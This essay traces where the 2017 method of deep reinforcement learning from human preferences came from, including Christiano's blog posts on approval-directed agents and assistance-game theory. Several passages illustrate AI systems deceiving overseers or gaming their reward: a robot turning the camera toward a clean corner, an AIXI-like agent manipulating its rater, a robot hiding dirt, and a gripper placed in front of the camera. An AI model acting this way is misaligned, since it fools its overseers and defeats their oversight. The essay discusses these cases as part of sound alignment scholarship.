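Each of these rows can be explained without assistance games, but some are much better evidence than others of what the authors took from whom.

The preference formula reveals least. Most of the earlier work also needed a rule for how often a person picks the worse option when the hidden scores differ by $z$. APRIL only penalised violated rankings. Wilson's group used the bell curve, borrowing from earlier work on preference learning, and Akrour's group introduced a rule of its own in 2014. The chance of choosing the option with the higher score is, in the three cases,

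$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\delta+z}{2\delta}\right), \qquad 0.05 + \frac{0.9}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma$ and $\delta$ set the amount of noise, and the last expression is the 2017 rule with its 10% of random answers. With suitable scaling, the bell curve and the Bradley–Terry curve almost coincide except when $z$ is large. The bigger difference is in how the rules treat careless mistakes. Under the 2014 rule a user never errs once the gap exceeds $\delta$, while the 2017 rule always leaves a 5% chance of the wrong answer. That suits contractors who judge hundreds or thousands of clips better than it would suit a simulated expert.

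The formula in the 2017 paper could have come from *Programming by Feedback*, which describes the Luce–Shepard rule as one of the two usual choices before setting it aside. With two options, that rule reduces to Bradley and Terry's formula, and the early preprint of the 2017 paper credits Luce and Shepard. But the formula could also have come from many other places. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same model for chess tournaments in 1929, before Bradley and Terry.

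Short segments are much better evidence of borrowing, because most work on preferences between runs didn't use them. Akrour and colleagues noted in 2014 that whole runs take longer to watch and make ranking mistakes more likely, while Wilson's short runs require someone to know in advance which starting states are worth looking at. The 2017 method avoids the second problem by cutting its clips from the agent's own training runs, so they start in states the agent has reached. Both APRIL and *Programming by Feedback* had suggested finding out which fragments of a run an expert liked or disliked, but left this to future work. Christiano and colleagues cite all three papers. In Wilson's case, the combination of a distinctive shared feature and an explicit credit is about as strong as evidence of borrowing gets without testimony.

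The rule for choosing questions has more varied sources. Suppose three reward models put the chance that a person prefers the left clip in a pair at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The models disagree, so an answer would count against at least one of them. If all three give 0.5 for another pair, their predictions are as uncertain as possible but don't disagree, and the clips may be equally good. The 2017 method asks about the first pair. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Daniel's rule, which also relies on the reward model's uncertainty but favours attempts that might turn out to be very good. The 2017 rule is closer in form to query by committee, an older technique for training classifiers that requests a label when two plausible classifiers disagree about it. Wilson's group adapted that technique in 2012, asking a question when two plausible target policies would behave differently. Their results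 were mixed, as were those of 2017.

### From features to pixels

The most important change was to the reward model. Akrour's group used a weighted sum of features, and Daniel's used a flexible function of a few known features, such as the forces at the robot's fingertips. Neither would have worked well on the input to the Atari reward model, which consists of four grey-scale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers.

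Pong shows why a weighted sum of pixels fails. Let the ball approach the agent's edge of the screen either high or low, and let the paddle also be either high or low. The screen is good when the two match and bad when they don't. Now count the lit pixels. The two good screens together show a high ball, a high paddle, a low ball and a low paddle, and so do the two bad ones. A linear reward adds a fixed amount for each lit pixel, so

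$$r(\text{high, high}) + r(\text{low, low}) = r(\text{high, low}) + r(\text{low, high})$$

It therefore can't rate both good screens above both bad ones, whatever its weights are and however many comparisons people make.

A programmer could solve this by adding a feature for the distance between ball and paddle, but that would be close to writing the reward function by hand, and each game would need its own features. Clustering the screens as APRIL clusters sensor readings probably wouldn't help much. A ball covers only a few pixels, so screens that differ only in its position look almost identical. The clusters would mostly reflect larger changes, such as changes in the scenery.

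A deep network learns its own features, but it needs more examples. Biyik, Huynh and colleagues, in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, describe the same dilemma for learning from demonstrations: some methods require a reward that is linear in predefined features, and less structured ones require a tremendous amount of data. Short clips reduce the human time needed for each comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time. Training a deep reward network on rankings of whole runs would have taken far more hours of watching. The deep network and the short clips therefore depend on each other, although they come from different predecessors.

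Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that a simpler reward model would have been enough for the robot tasks, whose true rewards are simple. They used a neural network so that the same setup could also learn behaviours such as the backflip.

Earlier work had also used deep networks to learn rewards. In 2016 Finn, Levine and Abbeel published guided cost learning, which fits a neural network to demonstrations while a policy trains against it. The network predicts costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Ho and Ermon's method of the same year trains a network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from an expert's, and rewards the agent when the network classifies its behaviour as the expert's. Because that reward keeps changing as the network improves, the 2017 paper cites Ho and Ermon for its choice of learning algorithm. The 2017 robot experiments have much the same structure,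 but use people's comparisons instead of an expert's demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues cite both papers and place their own work in this "recent trend of scaling reward learning methods to large deep learning systems".

Berkeley contributed to the 2017 method through Abbeel, who co-wrote the papers on trust region policy optimization and assistance games. Its contribution to the algorithm itself was in deep learning and policy optimization.

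### A parallel case at Berkeley

A second Berkeley paper helps in judging how much these resemblances mean. In July 2017, a month after the preprint by Christiano's team, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) presented *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* at a robotics conference. People compared two trajectories of a simulated car, and the system inferred a reward function from their choices. The paper gives familiar reasons for using comparisons. People find it hard to demonstrate the motion of a robot arm with many joints, or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and hard to say how much numerical reward a trajectory deserves.

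Researchers submit conference papers months in advance, so neither group can have worked from the other's published paper. They may have shared drafts or talked, but nothing in the algorithms suggests it. Sadigh and colleagues' program creates each question by searching for a pair of physically possible trajectories whose comparison should rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, rather than by cutting clips out of training runs. They learn a reward for driving and have no counterpart to the deep network that processes Atari screens.

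These two papers address the same problem, explain it the same way and propose the same solution, yet neither seems to be based on the other. If they had appeared ten years apart, a historian might well have concluded that the later one came from the earlier. Similarity is weak evidence of borrowing between any other two papers as well. Akrour's group and Christiano's both learned rewards from comparisons of trajectories, but that shows very little by itself. The case for borrowing rests on the explicit credits and on details such as the short clips.

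Anca Dragan, who co-wrote Sadigh's paper, had helped introduce assistance games the year before. Yet the abstract says that the work builds on label ranking, the technique that Cheng and colleagues had brought into reinforcement learning in 2011. If learning from comparisons had grown out of assistance games, this paper would be a likely place to find that stated. An abstract has little room for intellectual history, and Dragan was one of four authors, but the description suggests that even people who knew assistance games well regarded comparisons as a tool from the preference literature.

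*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) is another parallel. It extended TAMER to high-dimensional inputs in September 2017, and Peter Stone co-wrote both papers. It is weaker evidence of independent development, because the June preprint had been public for three months. But the team had an older method of its own to build on, and it kept that method's real-time scores, whereas Christiano's team used comparisons. By 2017, applying deep learning to an existing method for human feedback was probably an obvious thing to try, as it had been for imitation a year earlier.

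### How much was new

Some readers, including the NIPS reviewer who called the 2017 paper a trivial extension, concluded that its only novelty was scale. Christiano and colleagues largely agree on the facts. They write in their introduction that others had considered the basic approach before, and that their key contribution was to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and to learn much more complex behaviours. The dispute is over whether scaling was difficult enough to count as a contribution.

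The experiments that removed parts of the method showed that scaling took more than bigger networks. On Atari, the researchers also trained the reward model on 500 comparisons of random play before the agent began to learn, because an agent that follows an untrained reward model may learn a bad policy and never unlearn it. For the robots, they had to encourage extra exploration, since the usual settings produce too little exploration when the reward is changing. These steps addressed problems that had hardly come up in earlier work with a dozen rankings and a linear reward, though they were not new ideas about learning from people.

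"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" claims to have learned "by far the most complex behaviors yet" from human feedback. This is right about the length and visual complexity of the tasks, but it needs some qualification. The paper included a simple pole-balancing problem to represent the difficulty of earlier tasks. That is fair to Akrour and Wilson, whose control problems had at most four state variables, but less fair to Daniel's group, who trained a physical robot hand, whereas the 2017 experiments all took place in simulation. However, the hand used one set of joint parameters for each grasp and its reward model worked from fingertip forces, while an Atari agent has to choose a new action many times a second from raw pixels. The paper also aimed to let people without technical training teach the agent, which had a precedent in the TAMER experiments of 2009.

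None of the earlier work had shown that the amount of human feedback needed would stay manageable. Learning an Atari game takes millions of steps, and before 2017 it was reasonable to doubt that a few hours of human attention could guide that much training. Christiano and colleagues claim "the first evidence" that such techniques can scale economically to state-of-the-art systems, and nothing in the earlier papers contradicts them. This contribution didn't require a new theory. The preference literature and the deep imitation work of 2016 account for the method well enough, but they don't explain why researchers at two AI laboratories wanted to scale up human feedback.

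## What the authors had written before 2017

When the 2017 paper appeared, Paul Christiano had been writing about human feedback for more than two years on a blog about what he called "AI control". Its index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, describes the posts as speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems and credits a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

Christiano used "AI control" to mean something closer to what people now call alignment. Researchers now mostly use the term for measures that keep a system from doing harm even if its aims conflict with ours. In *AI alignment topics*, a note on research funding, he defines alignment as building AI systems that robustly advance human interests. He described a similar goal for AI control in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, where he wanted systems to become more helpful to people as they became more capable.

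### Approval instead of goals

Most thinking about AI safety in 2014 assumed that advanced machines would pursue goals, and asked how to give them the right ones. Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents* (2014) describes an alternative. A human called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

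$$a^* = \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}[\text{Hugh's rating of } a]$$

Hugh seldom actually has to rate anything, because Arthur acts on a prediction of Hugh's rating. This lets one person oversee many agents. It also means the imagined Hugh can use assistants, powerful computers and hindsight, and can spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second.

Christiano thought this was safer mainly because of what happens when people make mistakes. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur's work becomes careless too, and Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to work against its users and hide the problem. It may also resist having its goal corrected, whereas Arthur will accept a change to his design if Hugh would approve of it.

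Another advantage was that people could start small. Bostrom had discussed "indirect normativity", which means specifying what is good by describing how to find out. Applying this to outcomes requires an overseer who could in principle evaluate the entire future of the universe. Arthur's overseer only has to evaluate the next action, so Christiano hoped to begin with simple agents and overseers and improve both together.

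The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of his decisions. In chess, for example, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, when he should play the ones that actually are. Christiano proposed fixing this by giving Hugh more time and help, or by having him rate smaller steps, such as which lines of play to explore.

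Hugh also has to choose his ratings carefully. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive across a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh should instead penalise excessive caution only slightly. If he gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for staying off, Arthur stays off, because driving across still has an expected rating of only 0.99.

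The essay sketches three ways a programmer might define approval. One relies on a system that can answer questions in ordinary language, and another on a precise mathematical definition. In the third, Arthur learns from examples. He keeps a statistical model of his observations and Hugh's ratings, takes the action with the highest predicted rating, and updates the model whenever Hugh gives an actual rating. This third version is the closest to the 2017 method, and Christiano was least comfortable with it. He considered it promising but wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high.

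He also doubted that a blind search for programs that perform well could produce an approval-directed agent, because there was little data on approval and an agent that earned high ratings in tests might not earn them elsewhere. He later withdrew this conclusion in a note added to the essay, apparently in 2016, saying that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, could probably produce such agents. The 2014 proposal was not a plan for deep reinforcement learning, but he had come to see the two as compatible before the 2017 paper.

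### Two posts that outline the algorithm

Christiano came much closer to the 2017 algorithm in two shorter posts, *Efficient feedback* and *Optimizing with comparisons*, which both appear to date from 2015. They are among the 41 titles in the blog's index, which he last edited on 2 February 2016. The edit date isn't conclusive, because a site can add posts to an index without anyone editing the page. But the research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) gives exact dates for six of his posts, and the index includes all three from September to December 2015 but none of the three from January to April 2016. If the index stops around the end of 2015, both posts were public about a year and a half before the 2017 paper, and some months before Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games.

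The running example in "Efficient feedback" is a system that answers questions in ordinary language. Its developers could collect questions and have people write the answers, but Christiano sees several drawbacks. Training on those answers treats every answer unlike the human one as equally worthless. It also pushes the system to answer as a person would, even when it could do better or should respond that it doesn't know. And once real users ask follow-up questions, the conversation may look nothing like the training data.

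If people score the system's own answers instead, these problems largely go away, but the scores are of little use for training any other system. The scores also go out of date, because the system gives different answers as it improves, and people have to score those too.

To reduce the work, Christiano suggests training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and, in parallel, using it to train the question-answering system. He calls this very straightforward in a sense, but suspects that making it work well would be challenging. He also recommends active learning, in which the system asks people about the cases where their answers would be most informative.

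Christiano gives two reasons for working on cheaper human feedback. Several of his approaches to AI control needed a great deal of human interaction, so cheaper feedback would make them more competitive with approaches that needed less. The cost was also already limiting experiments. He and his colleagues took on the same practical problem in 2017. This is very good evidence of motive, because he wrote down his reasons before he had any results to explain.

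"Efficient feedback" leaves open whether people should give scores or comparisons. In "Optimizing with comparisons", Christiano imagines being the rater and finds scoring really hard. He often can't judge how good an option is in absolute terms, because that depends on what the system can do and what else it could have done. Scores also have to be sensitive enough to reward small improvements, yet consistent from one judgment to the next. If two answers deserve 0.70 and 0.71 but a rater's scores vary by 0.05 from day to day, the variation hides the difference, although the same rater might see at once which answer is better when shown them side by side.

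He then proposes to "learn a function to predict which of two outputs a human would prefer", and to use it to train the system that produces the outputs. He expects this to work better than predicting scores, especially early in training, when all the outputs are bad. He also lists imitation learning as a use for comparisons, but calls training on predicted preferences the most important application. This proposal and the parallel training in "Efficient feedback" together outline the 2017 method.

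| What Christiano proposed | Post | Counterpart in the 2017 method |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator that learns to predict human ratings while it trains the main system | "Efficient feedback" | The reward model and the policy, which train at the same time |
| New feedback as the system's behaviour changes | "Efficient feedback" | Comparisons throughout training |
| Active learning | "Efficient feedback" | Questions about pairs on which the reward models disagree |
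| Comparisons instead of scores | "Optimizing with comparisons" | A choice between two clips |
| A learned predictor of preferences that trains an actor | "Optimizing with comparisons" | A reward model that fits the comparisons and trains the agent |

The mathematics is different, though, because Christiano doesn't assume that a hidden score explains people's preferences. He writes $C(a, a')$ for how strongly a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $a'$, on a scale from $-1$ to $1$. If raters prefer answer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. Christiano therefore treats $C$ as the payoff in a game between two players who each submit an answer. If all three preferences are equally strong, the best strategy is to submit each answer a third of the time, since an opponent can exploit any other mixture.

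Ordinary scores are the special case

$$C(a, a') = V(a) - V(a')$$

where $V$ is the value of an output. The 2017 method uses a version of this special case. Rearranging its preference formula (and leaving out the 10% of random answers) gives

$$\ln\frac{\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]}{\hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1]} = \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)$$

so the strength of a preference, measured in log-odds, is a difference between two totals. This gives up the ability to represent circular preferences. In return, the agent gets an ordinary reward that existing reinforcement learning algorithms can maximise.

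Several other parts of the 2017 method are missing from the posts. Christiano doesn't suggest cutting behaviour into short clips, dividing a judgment among the individual steps of a clip, or using the Bradley–Terry formula. He mentions the general idea of active learning but no particular rule for it. The academic literature is still the likelier source for these parts.

The posts leave it unclear whether Christiano took the "basic approach" from Akrour's group, which the 2017 paper credits for it. He names very little earlier research in them, mentioning Ross and Bagnell's work on imitation in one and Abbeel and Ng's on apprenticeship learning in the other, but not Akrour, Wilson or Daniel. He expected work on efficient feedback to be continuous with research on semi-supervised and active learning. He may already have known the preference literature, since blog posts don't have to cite earlier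 work. But he may also have arrived at the basic design on his own and found the precedents later, in which case the 2017 credit acknowledges earlier work rather than the source of his idea.

Another post in the index, *Reward engineering*, suggests what he had in mind. Christiano lists existing methods that replace a hard-to-optimise objective with a more convenient one supplied by a machine learning system. One is the generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce samples that a second network, trained to detect fakes, classifies as real. Another is temporal difference learning, in which a system learns to predict the future by predicting its own next prediction. He borrows the name "reward engineering" from the researcher Daniel Dewey and applies the idea first to human feedback. His "simple proposal" is to train a learner to predict human judgments and use its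 predictions in place of real judgments.

Ho and Ermon applied adversarial networks to imitation in 2016. The 2017 design resembles their method, perhaps partly because both drew on adversarial networks. Christiano also returned to the subject in 2016, in a longer post on the reward engineering problem. He asked how to reward an agent so that people would be happy with any behaviour that earned a high reward, assuming that they had help from an overseer smarter than the agent.

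### Approval now, or reward over time

The 2017 agent and an approval-directed agent choose their actions by different rules. An approval-directed agent takes the action it expects the overseer to rate highest now. The 2017 agent maximises the sum of predicted rewards over time, so it will accept a low reward now if enough reward follows.

Take a robot that is supposed to tidy a room and whose overseer watches through a camera. It can tidy the floor, or it can turn the camera towards a corner that is already clean. The overseer dislikes it when the robot moves the camera, but afterwards the pictures look excellent. Suppose that a model of the overseer's judgment gives these values, and that both agents use it:

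| Action | This step | Next step | Step after that | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the floor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Turn the camera | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The approval-directed agent tidies the floor because 0.6 is higher than 0.1, while the 2017 agent turns the camera because 1.9 is higher than 1.8. The advantage of turning the camera grows by 0.3 with every further step, so over a long enough period it would outweigh even a heavy penalty for the turn itself. To correct the behaviour, people would have to see clips of it, understand what had happened, and make choices that lower the predicted reward for the misleading pictures as well as for the turn.

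Christiano had this kind of difference in mind in 2014 when he compared Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent that maximises its total future reward. Both might learn that their ratings come from whatever a human types in. AIXI would then have a reason to manipulate the human, but Arthur would not try to, because he acts only on his prediction of how Hugh will rate the present action. The 2017 agent is more like AIXI than Arthur in this respect, although it is far too limited to plan such manipulation.

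Mistaken ratings can mislead even an approval-directed agent. Hugh might give a high rating to an action because he doesn't understand it, and an agent that searches for approval might find that action. Christiano hoped to avoid this by making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur wouldn't look for Hugh's mistakes. The 2017 method has no counterpart to this and relies on continued feedback instead.

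Adding up rewards also has a great advantage, because people only have to recognise success, not know which actions lead to it. A chess player who would never approve of giving up a queen can still see that the position ten moves later is winning, and an agent that adds up rewards can learn the sacrifice from that. An approval-directed agent would make the same move only if its overseer could foresee the consequences. If Hugh's ratings correctly accounted for all of an action's consequences, the two rules would lead to the same choices.

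Approval-direction is closer to TAMER in how it chooses actions, because TAMER also leaves the trainer to judge long-term consequences. The 2017 method kept a different part of the proposal, a learned model of a person's judgment that stands in for the person most of the time. It dropped the one-step rule, on which much of Christiano's safety argument depended, and replaced the thoughtful Hugh with contractors who took three to five seconds over an answer. The 2014 essay is therefore a weak source for the method, but it does explain why Christiano wanted machines to depend on human judgment.

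### Expensive rewards

By 2016, Christiano was describing the difficulty of providing feedback as a problem in reinforcement learning. In a post on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, he divided an agent's training into labelled episodes, in which it sees its reward, and unlabelled episodes, in which it doesn't but still has to do well. A standard algorithm could ignore the unlabelled episodes, but then it would learn very slowly, so the challenge is to learn from them too. In one version of the problem, the labelled episodes are random, and in another, the agent chooses when to ask for its reward.

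*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from June 2016, calls the same problem scalable oversight. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should ideally maximise how happy its user would be after spending a few hours examining the result. This is very similar to the 2014 idea of a rating that Hugh would give after long consideration. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the robot needs a quicker signal, such as whether there is any visible dirt on the floor. But a robot could do well on that signal by hiding the dirt.

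Amodei, Christiano and their co-authors suggest using semi-supervised reinforcement learning to study this. One of their approaches is to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions in episodes where the agent doesn't see the reward. For a version with direct human feedback, they cite the 2014 paper on active reward learning by Daniel's group, so Amodei and Christiano knew at least part of the earlier literature a year before the 2017 paper.

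They also propose experiments that start with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and show the agent its reward in only 10% of episodes. Atari games would come next, with an agent that requests the rewards most useful to it. They suggest that the agent might learn how scoring works in Space Invaders from just a few well-chosen frames of exploding ships. The 2017 experiments followed much the same path from simulated control to Atari, but used comparisons in place of true rewards.

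Jan Leike, one of the 2017 authors, had studied agents that must give up some reward each time they observe what they have earned. He did this work with David Krueger, Owain Evans and John Salvatier in a 2016 workshop paper, which the 2017 paper cites for a better way of choosing questions. At each step the agent chooses an action and decides whether to see the reward. It earns the reward either way, but each observation subtracts a fixed amount from its total, and it aims to maximise what remains.

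Such an agent has to decide when a reward is worth paying to see. In an example with two slot machines, one always pays 0.5. The other pays either 0 every time or 1 every time, and both are equally likely. Without looking, the agent can expect 0.5 per step from either machine. If it plays the second machine once and pays to see the result, it can use the better machine from then on and expect 0.75 per step. Looking therefore gains an average of 0.25 for each remaining step, so at a cost of 2 it is worthwhile if more than eight steps remain.

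In more realistic problems the results are noisy, and the value of one query depends on what the agent might ask later. Krueger, Leike and their co-authors found the exact calculation intractable even for simple problems of this kind, so they tested rules of thumb instead. The 2017 method also uses a rule of thumb, disagreement between reward models, which doesn't measure how much an answer would improve the agent's behaviour. Leike's earlier work contains a more careful statement of the problem, but not the rule the 2017 team used.

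### Inferring what people want

Christiano had also considered the main alternative to asking people for judgments, inferring their goals from their behaviour. His post "The easy goal inference problem is still hard" describes a system that observes its user, infers the user's preferences and tries to help, perhaps asking clarifying questions. He found this approach promising, partly because researchers could start building such systems immediately. But he thought it relied on the optimistic assumption that one can model a human as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values behind the imperfect behaviour.

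The "easy" version of the problem assumes unlimited data on what a person would do in any situation. Even then, the system has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make. If someone keeps losing at chess, for example, they may be trying to win and playing badly, or they may be letting a child win. A system can check a predicted move against the game, but it can't check an inferred goal that way, because both explanations may predict the same moves.

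In an online discussion of the same problem, Christiano doubted that even his own behaviour reflected a fixed ranking of outcomes. People may contain processes with different goals, or have preferences that change over time and depend on the options available. He didn't believe he could learn more about his own preferences than someone else could by asking him questions. He accepted that inferring goals from behaviour might be a useful part of a solution, but objected to making it the whole solution.

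These doubts fit the choice he and his co-authors made in 2017 to ask people directly which clip was better. Asking directly didn't fully remove the difficulty, because the preference formula is itself a simple model of human error and can't correct for people who consistently prefer clips that only look good. But the formula has to model only deliberate answers to one kind of question, rather than everything a person does.

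The system in Christiano's post resembles the machine player in an assistance game, a framework that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in June 2016. The post probably dates from 2015 or earlier, so he is unlikely to have taken the idea from their paper.

He knew about the framework soon after it appeared. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out the same month and cites cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in its discussion of side effects. At least two of the 2017 authors had cited the framework a year before their own paper, so they already knew about it when they left it out of the early preprint. The 2016 paper mentions the framework as a way for machines to take account of other people's interests. For the problem of expensive human feedback, the paper turns to semi-supervised reinforcement learning and a learned model of the reward.

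## In what sense the method is an assistance game

Whether the 2017 method is an assistance game depends on whether the term refers to the problem or the solution. The agent's situation fits the definition of the problem, with small adjustments, but the agent lacks most of the distinctive features of the solutions.

### The game

Suppose a robot watches someone make coffee every morning and infers, by inverse reinforcement learning, that coffee is rewarding. If it adopts that reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to explain why their robot has a different, permanent objective, which is to maximise the human's reward without knowing at first what that is. Their game consists of:

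- a set of world states $\mathcal{S}$
- a set of actions for the human, $\mathcal{A}^H$, and one for the robot, $\mathcal{A}^R$
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters, each describing something the human might want
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that both players share
- a probability distribution over the starting state and $\theta$, which both players know
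- a discount factor $\gamma$

At the start, chance picks the state and $\theta$, and only the human sees $\theta$. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The same reward counts for both, but the robot's policy can't depend on the number, which would give away information about $\theta$. The best pair of policies maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

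In an assistance game, the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither teaching nor learning is part of the definition.

Assistance games had a forerunner in "A decision-theoretic model of assistance", a 2014 paper by Fern, Natarajan, Judah and Tadepalli about helping someone whose goal is hidden. They modelled the person as part of the environment, whereas Hadfield-Menell's group made the person a player, which allows the theory to describe the person's motive to teach. Fern and Tadepalli had also co-written the 2012 paper on trajectory preference queries that the 2017 paper credits for its way of querying people. Their work links assistance games to the preference literature outside Berkeley, although this doesn't show that either idea led to the other.

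### Two results from 2016

Cooperative games in which each player has private information are usually extremely hard to solve, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that their game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP is a planning problem for a single agent that can't see part of the state and keeps track of it with probabilities.

The proof relies on an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible $\theta$. The human then takes the action assigned to her own $\theta$. The coordinator observes everything except $\theta$, so the new problem has only $|\mathcal{S}| \cdot |\Theta|$ states. The robot can therefore play optimally using only the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$, without remembering the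 history of the game.

The reduced problem is still large. If the human has four actions and there are ten possible reward functions, the coordinator has $4^{10}$ rules to choose from at every step, or more than a million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues showed how to remove this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), after the 2017 paper came out. The reduction also assumes that the two players can agree on their policies in advance, but Hadfield-Menell's group concede that nobody can program a person to follow a policy.

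The other main result in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) is about demonstrations. In the paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Let $\theta$ be 0.49, so that staples are slightly more valuable. An expert who thinks only about her own output makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Their combined output is then worth about 4.1 more, although hers is worth 0.02 less.

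She is indifferent between the two when $92(1-\theta) = 51$, which gives $\theta = 41/92$. By symmetry, she should make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between $41/92$ and $51/92$, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert acting alone would make one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. So expert behaviour isn't always the best way to teach the robot, even when the robot expects it, and designers should expect experienced users to depart from it.

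Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation, on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. A program playing the human steered for the first half of each run, while the robot learned from the path by a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning. The robot then acted alone from a random position. In the run they illustrate, the expert program went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that was and little else. The teaching program visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, teaching beat expert demonstration on all three measures, one of which was how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true reward function. Because no people took part, the experiment is evidence about how one should teach such a robot, not how people actually do.

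### The 2017 setting as a game

To describe the 2017 method in these terms, we can match the parts as follows.

| Part of the assistance game | Counterpart in the 2017 setting |
|---|---|
| World state | The state of the Atari game or simulated robot, plus the two clips on the person's screen |
| Robot's actions | Game controls or joint torques, and the choice of clips to show |
| Human's actions | Left, right, tie or "can't tell" |
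| Reward parameter $\theta$ | What the person wants, such as a backflip |
| Starting probabilities for $\theta$ | Not stated, though the design of the reward network makes some reward functions easier to learn than others |
| Human's policy | The preference formula, with 10% of answers at random |

The human's moves affect the Atari game or the simulated robot only through what the system learns from them. Christiano and colleagues mention this restriction in their sentence about the framework.

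The "robot" in this table has to be the whole training system, including the reward model and the program that selects clips. The Atari policy alone would not count as a player that learns from the human, because its input is only the last few frames of the game. The human's answers affect it only when training changes its weights.

The method matches the definition of an assistance game least closely in what the players can see. In the 2016 definition, the human observes every state and action. The 2017 raters saw less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and some things weren't visible even in the clips. For example, the standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, but video doesn't show torques, so the researchers removed the penalty from the reward. This isn't a serious objection to calling the method an assistance game, since theorists have extended the framework to players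 with a limited view, as in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2025).

The 2017 method also differs from the game in that its policy trains on the reward model's predictions, whereas the game's robot earns the human's true reward. When OpenAI's simulated robot put its gripper between the object and the camera, the clip looked convincing and the policy's training signal was high, but the true reward for grasping was zero. One can still call this a bad move in an assistance game, because the reward model is the system's estimate of the shared reward.

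With these adjustments, the 2017 setting is an instance of the assistance-game framework. That describes the problem and doesn't show whether the paper drew on the theory of assistance games.

### What a good player would do

Suppose a machine has to choose between two goals. It gives probability 0.6 to the person wanting A and 0.4 to the person wanting B. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking costs 0.1. If the machine acts on its best guess, it expects to earn

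$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$$

and if it asks first and gets a truthful answer, it earns $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. It should ask. If 5% of answers are wrong, which is the lowest error rate the 2017 preference formula allows, asking still yields $0.95 - 0.1 = 0.85$. But if the machine were already 95% sure of A, it should go ahead, since guessing would then yield 0.95 and even a truthful answer only 0.9.

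A machine that solves an assistance game makes this calculation as part of choosing what to do. The 2017 agent can't, because none of its actions sends a question. A separate program sends the questions, at a rate that the researchers fixed beforehand. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came at the very beginning, from a policy that hadn't learned anything yet. After $T$ further frames of training, the rate was proportional to

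$$\frac{2\times 10^6}{T + 2\times 10^6}$$

so it had halved after two million frames. On Atari the constant was five million. With human raters the schedule was only approximate, because the contractors worked at uneven speeds.

This schedule takes account of the value of information in a general way. Christiano and colleagues chose it to balance the need for a good reward model early on against the need to update it as the agent reached new situations. But they made that judgment once, for the whole run. If the reward models disagreed about something important after 40 million frames, that would affect which clips the person saw next, but not how many.

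The agent's policy also doesn't account for uncertainty about the reward. The system averages its reward models into a single estimate, and the policy trains on that average. In the example, the policy would receive a reward of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so it would choose A. It would make the same choice if A were known to be worth exactly 0.6.

Averaging has some basis in theory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that once the human has stopped giving information, the robot's best policy is to maximise the average reward under its remaining uncertainty. If there were a third option worth 0.7 whichever goal the person had, an agent trained on the average would correctly take it. Three reward models are only a rough substitute for a full probability distribution, but maximising their average is close to the best policy when no more feedback is coming. During training, though, the human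 will give more feedback, and an agent with this information could plan for it.

### Planning to find out

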